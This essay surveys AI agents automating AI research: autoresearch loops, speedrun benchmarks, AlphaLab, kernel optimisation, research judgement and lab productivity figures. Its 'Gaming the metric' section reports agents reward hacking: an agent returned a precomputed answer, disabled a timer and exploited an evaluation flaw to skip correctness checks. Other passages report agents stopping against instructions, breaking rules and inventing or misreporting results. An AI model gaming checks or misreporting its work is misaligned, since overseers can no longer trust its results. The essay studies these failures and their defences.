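Karpathy had an agent work for two days on nanochat, which he thought he had already tuned fairly well by hand. Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that the agent ran about 700 trials and found 20 improvements. The trials used a 12-layer model. When Karpathy applied the changes to a 24-layer model, the time needed to match GPT-2 on eight H100 chips fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

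The improvements were mostly corrections to his own oversights. He had chosen poor settings for the running averages in AdamW and had not tuned the schedule for weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly during training. He had not applied weight decay to one set of embeddings at all. A missing multiplier also spread attention too evenly over the tokens. An experienced engineer would understand any of these faults once it was pointed out. The agent found them because it could run hundreds of trials, which a person would find tedious.

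Five months earlier, when he released nanochat in October 2025, Karpathy said he had tried agents a few times and found them unhelpful on balance, perhaps because the code was too unlike their training data. The models had improved by March, but the task had also changed. In October he wanted help writing an unusual program from scratch, and no score could measure whether an agent had understood his design. The program already existed by March, and the agent only had to lower a number.

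A second round of changes brought the time down to 1.65 hours, according to the software company Apidog, so the two rounds together saved 18%. The second round refined two mechanisms that contestants had already used in the NanoGPT speedrun. People made the largest single saving on nanochat's leaderboard that year by switching to a better dataset in early March, which cut the time by 27%, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. Autoresearch could not have found that improvement because it keeps the data fixed.

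Others soon tried the loop. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, let it run overnight on a model trained on company data and reported a 19% gain after 37 trials. Nobody outside Shopify can check that figure, and it reveals little about how well the model had been tuned beforehand.

Critics told Karpathy he had rediscovered automated machine learning, which includes the neural architecture search that Google tried in 2017. He replied that the older search was useless by comparison, since a language model can write any code, learn from earlier trials and look things up online. The agent has more freedom than a search through a fixed list of parts. It also starts with far more human knowledge, both in the program it edits and in the text used to train it.

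Karpathy expects every leading lab to use such loops, with many agents tuning small models and applying the best ideas to larger ones. He admits this is more complex with a lab's much larger codebase, but calls it "just engineering".

### From copying records to beating them

In 2025, agents struggled with this kind of work even when researchers told them what to do. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned the early NanoGPT records into 19 tasks. Each gives the agent one record's program and asks it to match the speed of the next. The agent may get hints in three forms: pseudocode, a description in plain language, or a short imitation of a research paper. The score is the fraction of the human speedup that the agent recovers:

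fraction recovered = (t_old − t_agent) / (t_old − t_new)

If people cut the time from 10 minutes to 8, an agent that cuts it to 9 scores 0.5. Zhao and colleagues tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even with hints, the best agents recovered less than half of the speedup on average, and at most about a fifth without them. Those models are now old, but a high score from a newer one would be harder to interpret because its training text may include the record programs.

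By March 2026, the speedrun's official history credited four records to AI systems, each alongside a person. One system found that a setting had had no effect in the compiled program for months, which the human contestants had missed. None of the four records involved a deep new idea, but the same was true of most human records around that time. The history leaves out failed attempts and the compute the systems used, so it can't show how efficient they were.

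Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the company ran two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, on a separate track of the speedrun where contestants may change only the optimiser and related settings. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss. In two weeks the agents made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 chip-hours. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990.

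The 2% improvement took about $28,000 of compute at $2 per chip-hour, although the company used chips that would otherwise have been idle. Human contestants overtook the agents partway through, and both agents then built their best results on the new human methods. In one round, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

The agents also needed supervision. The staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check progress but sometimes because an agent had broken the rules or become fixated on one method. Claude Code kept declaring the search finished and waiting for input, despite instructions to continue. Codex rarely stopped but could spend hours adjusting the same few settings. Prime Intellect describes its setup as improvised and the result as a lower bound on what agents can do.

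### AlphaLab

*ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate loop at the bank Morgan Stanley. One agent first studies the data and reads earlier research. Others build the scoring program and look for faults in it. A "strategist" then proposes experiments, "workers" carry them out, and the system records the lessons in a shared file called the playbook.

In one task, the system had 50 experiments to find the best way to train a model with fewer than 100 million parameters in 20 minutes on one H100. Hogan and colleagues compared it with a simple loop like Karpathy's, also limited to 50 experiments, and with a single attempt by a model.

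| System | Model running it | Best score (bits per byte, lower is better) | Cost of using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaLab | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.758 | about $200 |
| AlphaLab | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.869 | about $120 |
| AlphaLab | GPT-5.2 | 0.970 | about $150 |
| AlphaLab | GPT-5.1-mini | no valid result | about $40 |
| Simple loop | GPT-5.2 | 1.020 | about $50 |
| Single attempt | GPT-5.2 | 1.248 | under $1 |

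The choice of model mattered more than the design of the loop. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Opus 4.6 improved the score by 0.212, while replacing the simple loop with AlphaLab improved it by 0.050. GPT-5.2 did worse partly because about 38% of its experiments failed, mainly due to changes in PyTorch's commands.

The simple loop did worse on a second task, forecasting traffic on Californian freeways, where it finished slightly behind a single attempt by the same model. Hogan and colleagues suggest that it got stuck in a local optimum, a design that no small change would improve, even though a very different design would be better. The loop accepts only changes that help immediately, so it can reject a new optimiser that would beat the old one with a different learning rate. Prime Intellect's agents tested new optimisers without first adjusting the learning rate and then abandoned them, perhaps wrongly.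 Keeping several lines of work going at once reduces the risk of getting stuck but takes more compute.

### Faster code

Anthropic runs the same test on each model it releases. The model is given a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52× in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

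Anthropic warns against reading 52× as a speedup of real training, since the result depends heavily on how much the original program can be improved. The same kind of work gained 11% on nanochat, which an expert had already tuned. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same program. The human figure is less informative because it covers at most one working day and doesn't show what a person could reach in a month.

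AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, worked on code that Google used to train its models. It has Gemini models propose changes to a program, scores them with automatic tests, and builds further changes on the best versions. AlphaEvolve made one important kernel used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A 23% speedup saves about 19% of a kernel's running time, so this kernel must have taken up only about 5% of the total, and speeding it up further could not have saved more than that.

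In the earlier example of a 347-million-chip-hour run, a 1% saving is still worth about $7 million. Google also reported that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimise a kernel from months of expert work to days, and sped up a FlashAttention implementation by up to 32.5%.

Researchers often measure this skill with KernelBench, a set of operations for which a model must write correct, fast kernels. AlphaLab with GPT-5.2 wrote correct kernels for 110 of the 119 tasks it attempted. On average, they ran 4.4 times as fast as the code from PyTorch's compiler, and 83% of them were faster than that code. With Opus 4.6, the average speedup was 4.0 times.

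A few very large gains raise those averages considerably. Agents gain most on tasks that nobody has yet worked on carefully. One task multiplies a diagonal table, which is zero everywhere except along one line, by an ordinary table. PyTorch multiplied all the zeros too. With 4,000 rows and columns, skipping them removes all but one in 4,000 of the multiplications, and AlphaLab's kernels for such tasks ran 10 to 68 times as fast. On convolutions, which Nvidia's engineers have optimised for years, its kernels reached only 5% to 73% of the speed of the existing code. An instruction not to attempt them was then added to the playbook for later agents.

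AI models have also gained on people who do this work for a living. Anthropic used to give applicants for performance engineering jobs a take-home test in which they sped up a program on a simulated chip. Tristan Hume, who designed the test, writes in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (January 2026) that Claude Opus 4 did better than most applicants under the same time limit, and Opus 4.5 then matched the strongest ones. People could still beat the models when given unlimited time, but a test of a few hours could no longer identify the best engineers. Hume replaced it with odd programming puzzles that are unlike almost anything in the models' training text, but also less like the real job.

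### Gaming the metric

An agent that can run hundreds of trials may also find faults in the scoring. In 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3, when asked to speed up a kernel, searched the running program for the correct answer, which the scoring code had already calculated, and returned that instead of computing it. It also disabled the command that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish, so the measured time was meaningless.

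Sakana AI, a Japanese company, ran into a similar problem that February. It announced kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code, but outsiders soon found that some of them did not do the required calculation. The company's system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation program to avoid the correctness check. In a later version of the work, which excludes the contaminated tasks, the average speedup was 1.49×.

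Autoresearch guards against this by putting the scoring code in a file that the agent is told not to edit. A stronger safeguard is to run that code in a separate process, with inputs the agent has never seen. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second set of test data. Its system, Arbor, can check a development score any number of times, but it adopts a change only if the change also improves the score on held-out data. This catches changes that work only on the development examples.

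The second score won't catch a kernel that exploits a faulty timer if both tests use that timer. The held-out score also becomes less independent each time the system uses it to accept or reject a change, so the final measurement should use data the search never used. For kernels, someone should also read the winner's code and time it with a separately written program, especially when the speedup looks too large for the hardware.

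### Noise that looks like progress

Training the same code twice gives slightly different scores because the starting parameters are random. A loop that keeps every new best score will therefore keep some useless changes. Suppose an agent tries 700 changes and none has any effect. The original code supplies the first score, and the kth score in a random series has a 1/k chance of being the best so far. The expected number of changes the loop keeps is:

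1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.1

The agent would report about six improvements and a steadily falling score even though nothing had improved. Most of Karpathy's 20 changes were probably real, since he reported that the gains added up and carried over to a larger model. Without such a check, we can't be similarly confident in the improvements from a loop.

Noise can also mislead the people who study these systems. Hogan and colleagues ran AlphaLab's experiment phase five times with GPT-5.2 and identical inputs. The best scores were 0.964, 0.970, 1.006, 1.011 and 1.020, where lower is better. They also ran the system once without the playbook and got 0.994. They compared this with the 0.970 from their main run and concluded that removing the playbook made the result 2.5% worse. But the five full runs also average 0.994, so the experiment provides no evidence that the playbook helped. Skipping the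 initial study of the data gave 1.091, well outside the range of the five runs, so that step probably did matter. The researchers call their single-run comparisons indicative rather than conclusive.

A builder can check promising trials by repeating them with different random starting points. Averaging n runs divides the noise by the square root of n. A builder needs about 18 runs of each version to show that a gain as large as the typical variation between runs is at least three standard errors from zero. A lower threshold would accept too many useless changes. Among 700 such changes, about 16 would appear to beat a well-measured baseline by two standard deviations, and about one would appear to beat it by three.

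Repeating every trial 18 times would be wasteful, so a sensible loop tries each change once and repeats only those that look good. On the speedrun track that Prime Intellect entered, new records must pass a statistical test of this kind. Some agents already recheck results without a fixed rule requiring it. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that improved written instructions for other models and tested promising versions on more examples before trusting them. At the end, the agent could choose a version other than the one with the highest validation score, and its choice sometimes did better on the final test.

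Accepted changes should also be retested later. Prime Intellect's agents tended to add components and rarely tried removing any, so the staff had them remove each one in turn and measure the effect. In Claude Code's last round, this saved about 20 steps, a third of its eventual lead over the human record, because some components were harmful.

### Gains that disappear in larger runs

An agent can learn something from short trials that is true only of short trials. AlphaLab's playbook, for example, included advice for later agents to turn off PyTorch's compiler. The compiler spends time at the start rewriting a program to run faster, and in a 20-minute run, compiling took more time than it saved. In a run lasting weeks, the faster code would save far more time than the few minutes spent compiling, so an engineer who copied the advice would slow the run down.

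Before autoresearch existed, Karpathy tuned the amount of text nanochat used per training step on a 12-layer model. At 26 layers, doubling that amount cut training time by about 5%. An agent that tests only small models would keep settling on the smaller amount.

Karpathy's transfer from 12 layers to 24 is a useful check, but both models are tiny. The nanochat run that matched GPT-2 in January took about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Beam's pretraining took roughly 77,000 times as much. Anthropic reports that a method its agents developed for supervising stronger models with weaker ones did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

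Before adopting a change, a builder should test it at three or more model sizes and plot the compute-equivalent gain against scale. The change is a good candidate for a large run if the gain holds steady or grows, but it should probably stay in the small model if the gain shrinks with each increase in size. Agents can run this test too, but each larger size takes much more compute, so someone has to decide which changes are worth testing at larger sizes.

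### Plain errors

GPT-5.1-mini failed in AlphaLab because it never managed to convert the loss into bits per byte, not because of its research ideas. Its 33 experiments produced scores from zero to infinity, so all of them were worthless. It eventually recorded the fault in its notes, but by then it had used up its budget.

A range check would have caught this in the first experiment. A score of zero means the model predicted every byte with certainty. Assigning equal probability to all 256 possible bytes gives exactly 8 bits per byte, so any trained model should score well below 8. The scoring program should also return the correct score for a short text that someone has scored by hand. To find such faults, AlphaLab has a "builder" agent write the scoring program, a "critic" that hasn't seen the builder's reasoning look for errors such as test data leaking into training, and a "tester" run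 automatic checks. Real problems usually disappear within five to ten rounds. The system then has to stop the critic, because a model told to find faults will keep reporting trivial ones.

No range check would have shown that the speedrun's compiled program was ignoring a setting, because the program ran normally and gave plausible results. An engineer can find this kind of fault by giving the setting an absurd value and seeing whether anything changes.

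Agents also make errors when they report on experiments. When Prime Intellect asked Claude to compare the two agents' work, Claude said that Codex had never repeated its results with different random starting points. Codex had done so, but Claude missed the files because they were named differently. A separate monitoring agent, also running on Claude, listed Codex's best result as 3,027 steps when Codex had already reached about 2,950. The staff noticed these errors because they looked at the data themselves. A fixed program that calculates the summary directly from the run logs would prevent most such errors.

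## Choosing problems and judging results

An experiment loop like autoresearch starts only after somebody has decided what to improve and how to score it. Those decisions take research judgement, as does much of the later work, such as deciding whether a disappointing result means the idea is wrong or the test was poor. AI companies have begun to measure how well agents make these judgements, but the results are harder to interpret than a kernel speedup.

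### Why a loop can't score the choice

Researchers have no agreed way to score a choice of problem. A laboratory that funds one project sees its results but not what the rejected projects would have produced. Feedback is also slow. Karpathy's agent got a score every few minutes, but a researcher may need months to discover that a direction was poor, and even a long career includes only a few dozen such choices. These limits make it hard to train a model to choose problems well, because reinforcement learning needs many tasks whose answers a grader can check.

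A wrong conclusion can also look right. Kaplan's rule for splitting compute suited small runs but wasted compute in large ones. If an agent had produced that rule, a program that checked only how well the curve fitted would have given it a perfect score.

### Better next steps

Anthropic has tried to measure a small part of this judgement. In real sessions from January to March 2026, in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, it found 129 moments when the researcher's next step sent the session off course for a while. It showed various Claude models only the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these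 comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so a score above 50% doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than they do. A much weaker chess player could often improve on a grandmaster's blunders. Anthropic itself says that the comparison is not like for like. When it ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

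The two results give a rough idea of what the model would need to win in ordinary work. If a share p of a researcher's decisions are detours and the rest are strong moves, then:

share won by the model = 0.64p + 0.20(1 − p)

This exceeds 50% only when p is above 0.68, so researchers would have to go wrong in more than two-thirds of their decisions before the model's suggestions were better overall. The estimate is crude because the 20% covers several models and because many real decisions are neither detours nor strong moves.

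Another problem is that nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge could see the faults in the researcher's path but not those the model's path might have had. The results fit the pattern that hindsight would produce, favouring the model at the bad moments and the researcher at the good ones. The second set does suggest that the judge was not simply favouring Claude's suggestions.

The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because both models faced the same moments and the same kind of judge. But with 129 moments, chance alone could shift each percentage by about eight points either way. Even so, models are probably getting better at choosing the next step. Anthropic says that day-to-day research is largely a chain of such steps, but a researcher could choose every step sensibly and still spend a year on an unimportant question.

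### Closing 97% of a gap

In a separate project, which it published in April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: can a weaker model reliably supervise the training of a stronger one? The score was the share of a performance gap that they closed:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap between floor and ceiling in about a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, the researchers' result would be 64.6% and the agents' would be 79.4%.

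The agents had roughly ten times as many hours as two people working a normal week, so the comparison doesn't show who would do better with equal effort. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed all the experiments and shared findings with one another, which is more than an agent has to do in autoresearch. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so the agents always knew whether a change had helped. The score measured success in the small setting well enough, but somebody still had to ask whether that success would carry over to other settings. When Anthropic tried the result on production-scale models, it did not transfer cleanly.

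### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do without such a score. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that their human authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents could not look up the findings. People who had spent months on the same questions then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

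One question was about how far a developer can control personas, the characters a language model can take on. The other was how to detect when the data given to TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, no longer resemble the earlier data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate credits for chips.

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
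|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken chip servers and ran hundreds of experiments, and this work impressed the graders. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

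The graders rejected the papers for poor reasoning. The agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and drew conclusions that the tests could not support. The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and argued that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap, a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The graders also found little new in the papers, and the prose was so dense that they struggled to tell what the agents had done.

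The graders thought both agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to ones the graders had tried themselves. But the agents gave up on their most ambitious ideas after weak tests. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. Neither agent started over, and both finished with over half their model budget unspent.

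The agents also had access to good criticism. Each could send its draft to a second agent that saw only the finished paper, and that reviewer never recommended acceptance. In the TabPFN run, the reviewer pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not prove the general claim, which is almost exactly Nguyen's objection. The agent treated this as one comment among many and responded by adding caveats. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, wrote that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

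Kirgis and colleagues caution against concluding that models can already judge research and only need to learn to act on their judgement. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting some early drafts, and both agents cited its opinion in their final reports.

### How far the rejections can be trusted

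Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The agents had to hand in a paper and could not report that they had found nothing, which may have pushed them towards claiming a negative result. They had only six days, much less than the human authors had, but they left half their money unspent, so they were probably not short of resources.

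The software that ran the agents might also have limited their performance, so the team repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex program. This agent found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the first agent had mostly worked without one. Otherwise it failed in similar ways and managed its budget worse. It spent nearly all of the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly.

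The team could not test Anthropic's strongest models and plans to repeat the work with newer ones. A company may also have little need for agents that can write a NeurIPS paper. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the labs knows how much of the labs' progress comes from work on open questions like these and how much from improving a known score. Still, the agents failed at deciding what would count as evidence and when to start over, and labs need those skills whether or not they publish.

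### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not include judgement, and people at OpenAI still set the priorities, decide which ideas and results to pursue, and choose when to scale a system up or stop.

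People also often step in while agents work. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each of its researchers' requests would take a person and to judge which had succeeded. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take four to eight hours. OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced by type of work, from deciding what to do to reporting the findings. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text, but that share is a poor measure of its importance, since a decision to drop a project takes one sentence and the code for it may take thousands of lines.

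In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam looks at how often the agents succeeded without help. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, they did so only 86% of the time. By his reading, over the first seven months of 2026 they succeeded unaided 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. In METR's tests, Mythos Preview had an 80% success rate on tasks of three hours. OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose over those months, which is compatible with Naam's reading because OpenAI also counts successes where people helped.

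Naam thinks this shows how far agents are from doing research alone, since they would have to complete many tasks in a row. If each of 20 short tasks had an 86% chance of success, the chance of completing them all would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. That is too pessimistic as a forecast, because an agent can often notice a failed step and try again. He also warns that researchers' requests differ from METR's tasks, which have to make sense to somebody who knows nothing else about the project. A researcher's request may depend on last week's discussion. A researcher may also interrupt because they have changed their mind, and the count of unaided successes doesn't distinguish that from rescuing a lost agent.

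So the gap between three hours and 15 minutes probably reflects more than ability. But it shows that a score on self-contained tasks does not reliably predict how long a researcher can leave an agent unattended. Naam finds a similar pattern in Anthropic's figures, where AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research and development tasks but completes none autonomously.

### Debugging without a clear alarm

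Debugging falls between the work that agents do well and the work they do badly. It can require long chains of guesses, but when a job crashes, an agent can test a fix by checking whether the job runs. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally have taken two to three days.

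OpenAI reports less dramatic but broader evidence. Several of its teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask for technical help.

The evidence is weaker for faults that give no warning, such as a corrupted number or a setting that has no effect. Someone has to suspect such a fault before debugging can begin, and agents sometimes do. When a late test in the TabPFN run seemed to reverse the paper's main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. The team in that study also found five cases in which a helper agent had invented or misreported results. The lead agents had caught all five, though their instructions told them to double-check the helpers' work.

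Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another instance of Claude grades each session, and a session counts as a success only if the user didn't have to correct the agent. If Claude gave a convincing but wrong explanation and the engineer accepted it, the session could still count as a success. The improvement is too large to dismiss for that reason, but the measure is least reliable in cases where judgement matters most.

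### Is judgement one more skill?

Anthropic says people have an advantage "for now" in research judgement, which includes choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. But it argues that AI development may not need much of this judgement. Ideas like the transformer arrive years apart, and in between researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Agents are already good at that kind of work, as the 52-fold speedup on Anthropic's coding test suggests. If so, much of the work that advances the best models can be automated, even if coming up with the rare big ideas can't.

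Anthropic adds that people would still get more done if agents never acquired judgement, since each person could direct far more work. A standard formula, Amdahl's law, gives the limit. If directing the work takes a share s of the time and agents make everything else k times as fast, the whole process speeds up by:

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

With s at 5% and k at 10, this speedup is 6.9. Even infinitely fast agents could not take it past 20, because the human share of the work would still take 5% of the original time. In practice the limit may be much lower, since ten times as many experiments produce ten times as many results to judge. Anthropic says that its staff now generate far more ideas than they can pursue, and that reviewing code has become a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit. If agents lack taste, human labour remains the bottleneck and extra compute for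 agents helps less and less.

Anthropic also suggests that agents may learn judgement. Models once failed to explain jokes or solve linguistic riddles and later became good at both. The next-step comparison could be an early sign that judgement is improving in the same way. But people can recognise a good explanation of a joke at once, and so can supply plenty of examples, whereas it may take years to find out whether a research direction was right. Models might still learn some judgement from the many shorter decisions that researchers make in their sessions.

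Ilya Sutskever took a different view in his November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks scaling gave companies a safe way to spend money, because they knew that more data and compute would produce a better model. As a result, they all did much the same thing, and there were more companies than ideas. The supply of text for pretraining is finite, and he doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. He thinks the deeper problem is that models generalise far worse than people, as seen when they do brilliantly on tests but make silly mistakes in ordinary use. He expects new ideas to fix this, and the success of his company, Safe Superintelligence, depends on his being right.

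Sutskever's account of judgement fits the rejected papers well. An experiment can fail because the idea is wrong or because the code has a bug, and a researcher can't tell which from the result alone. According to Sutskever, a good researcher keeps debugging because they have a strong belief about how things ought to work, even before the data support it. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested dropped their best ideas after the first poor result. An experiment loop that discards any change that fails to improve the score does the same by design.

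Anthropic is probably right that most improvements are small, but small improvements may not account for most of the progress. Two large changes produced most of the measured gain in pretraining efficiency up to 2023. An agent that automated 95% of the work might therefore produce much less than 95% of the progress.

### What would settle it

Evidence since Sutskever's interview fits Anthropic's view better than his. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from AI. People remained in control and used the models mainly as assistants, though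 METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose response appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said one of METR's conclusions was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

This supports the weaker half of Anthropic's argument, that agents can speed up development while people keep the judgement. It is much weaker evidence on whether agents are acquiring judgement. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index METR used covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Sutskever thinks high scores on such tasks mislead people. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion. Outsiders can't check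 much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Anthropic would have stronger evidence if agents passed the kind of test that Kirgis and colleagues set, on many questions and with graders who don't know which papers came from an AI. A laboratory could also directly test how well agents choose problems. It could ask agents and experienced researchers to rank the same list of proposed experiments, seal the rankings, and then run a random sample that includes experiments both had ranked low. This takes compute, but it shows how rejected projects turn out, which ordinary research never does. If the agents' rankings predicted the results as well as the researchers' did, the case for keeping people in this job would be much weaker.

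Sutskever's view would gain support if scores on checkable tasks kept rising while agents still failed at open questions, or if a small team overtook much larger rivals with a new method. Several more years of rapid, broad improvement without such a method would be strong evidence against it. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces. Companies would need to weight each advance by its compute-equivalent gain, because otherwise a hundred learning-rate adjustments would count for more than the invention of the transformer.

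## What AI tools have done to engineering teams

AI companies don't yet publish the share of technical advances that AI produces. They publish other figures about their engineers' work, and people often confuse the share of code that AI writes, the volume of code, the output that staff think they produce and the speed at which models improve. A team can greatly increase one of these without increasing the others much.

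### Anthropic's figures

| Measure | Anthropic's figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | over 80% | May 2026 |
| Merged lines of code per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level | April to June 2026 |
| Output, as research staff estimate it | 4 times what they would produce without AI (median) | March 2026 |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% | August 2026 |
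| Speed of progress in the models | no sustained doubling attributable to AI | September 2026 |

Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into Anthropic's production code before the company released Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders put Claude's share at 90% or more when they also include scripts and experiments. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a figure similar to Anthropic's in April 2026. The share was lower outside the AI labs, at least in 2025. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the US, based on more than 30 million changes on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code.

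The eightfold rise in code volume is, in Anthropic's words, "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Two programs can do the same job with very different numbers of lines. Some of the new code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but the company would probably never have assigned an engineer to them for that long, so counting them as four years of output exaggerates their value.

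The 4× estimate comes from a poll of 130 research staff. Anthropic asked them to compare their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an earlier Anthropic report, warns that surveys like this seldom get well-calibrated answers.

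The 26% comes from an index of how much of the work Claude does, on a scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no people). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, when more than 90% was at AL3 or above. People therefore closely directed roughly two-thirds of the work in August. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels, so Claude was judging its own contribution. The index also doesn't measure how fast the work goes.

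The last figure comes from Anthropic's September 2026 system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. Two months later, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but it credited AI with most, not all, of the acceleration. If AI caused three-quarters of the extra speed, for example, it raised the rate of progress by a factor of 1.75, which is less than a doubling and so consistent with the system card.

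### Why the figures don't conflict

Writing code makes up only 25% to 35% of software development, according to Dubach (2026). Suppose it takes 30% of an engineer's time on a project, and the engineer can now do it eight times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The project then takes 0.70 + 0.30/8 = 0.74 of the old time, so the engineer is about 1.4 times as fast. For a fourfold gain, agents would have to remove three-quarters of the old hours, which they could do only by also taking over much of the other work, such as debugging and running experiments. They have taken over some of this work at Anthropic, so the gain there is probably well above 1.4×.

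Progress also need not rise as fast as output. A researcher who can set up four times as many experiments still needs chips to run them, and the extra experiments are probably less promising than those the researcher would have run anyway. If progress rose with the square root of output, a real fourfold increase in output would only double progress. If staff had overestimated the increase, progress would less than double.

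Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in staff or compute only if each one-point gain on an index of model capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is about 9% per point, though they think it has been rising. They based the estimate on speedups that engineers report, so the true figure is lower if engineers overestimate their gains.

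### Trials and field studies

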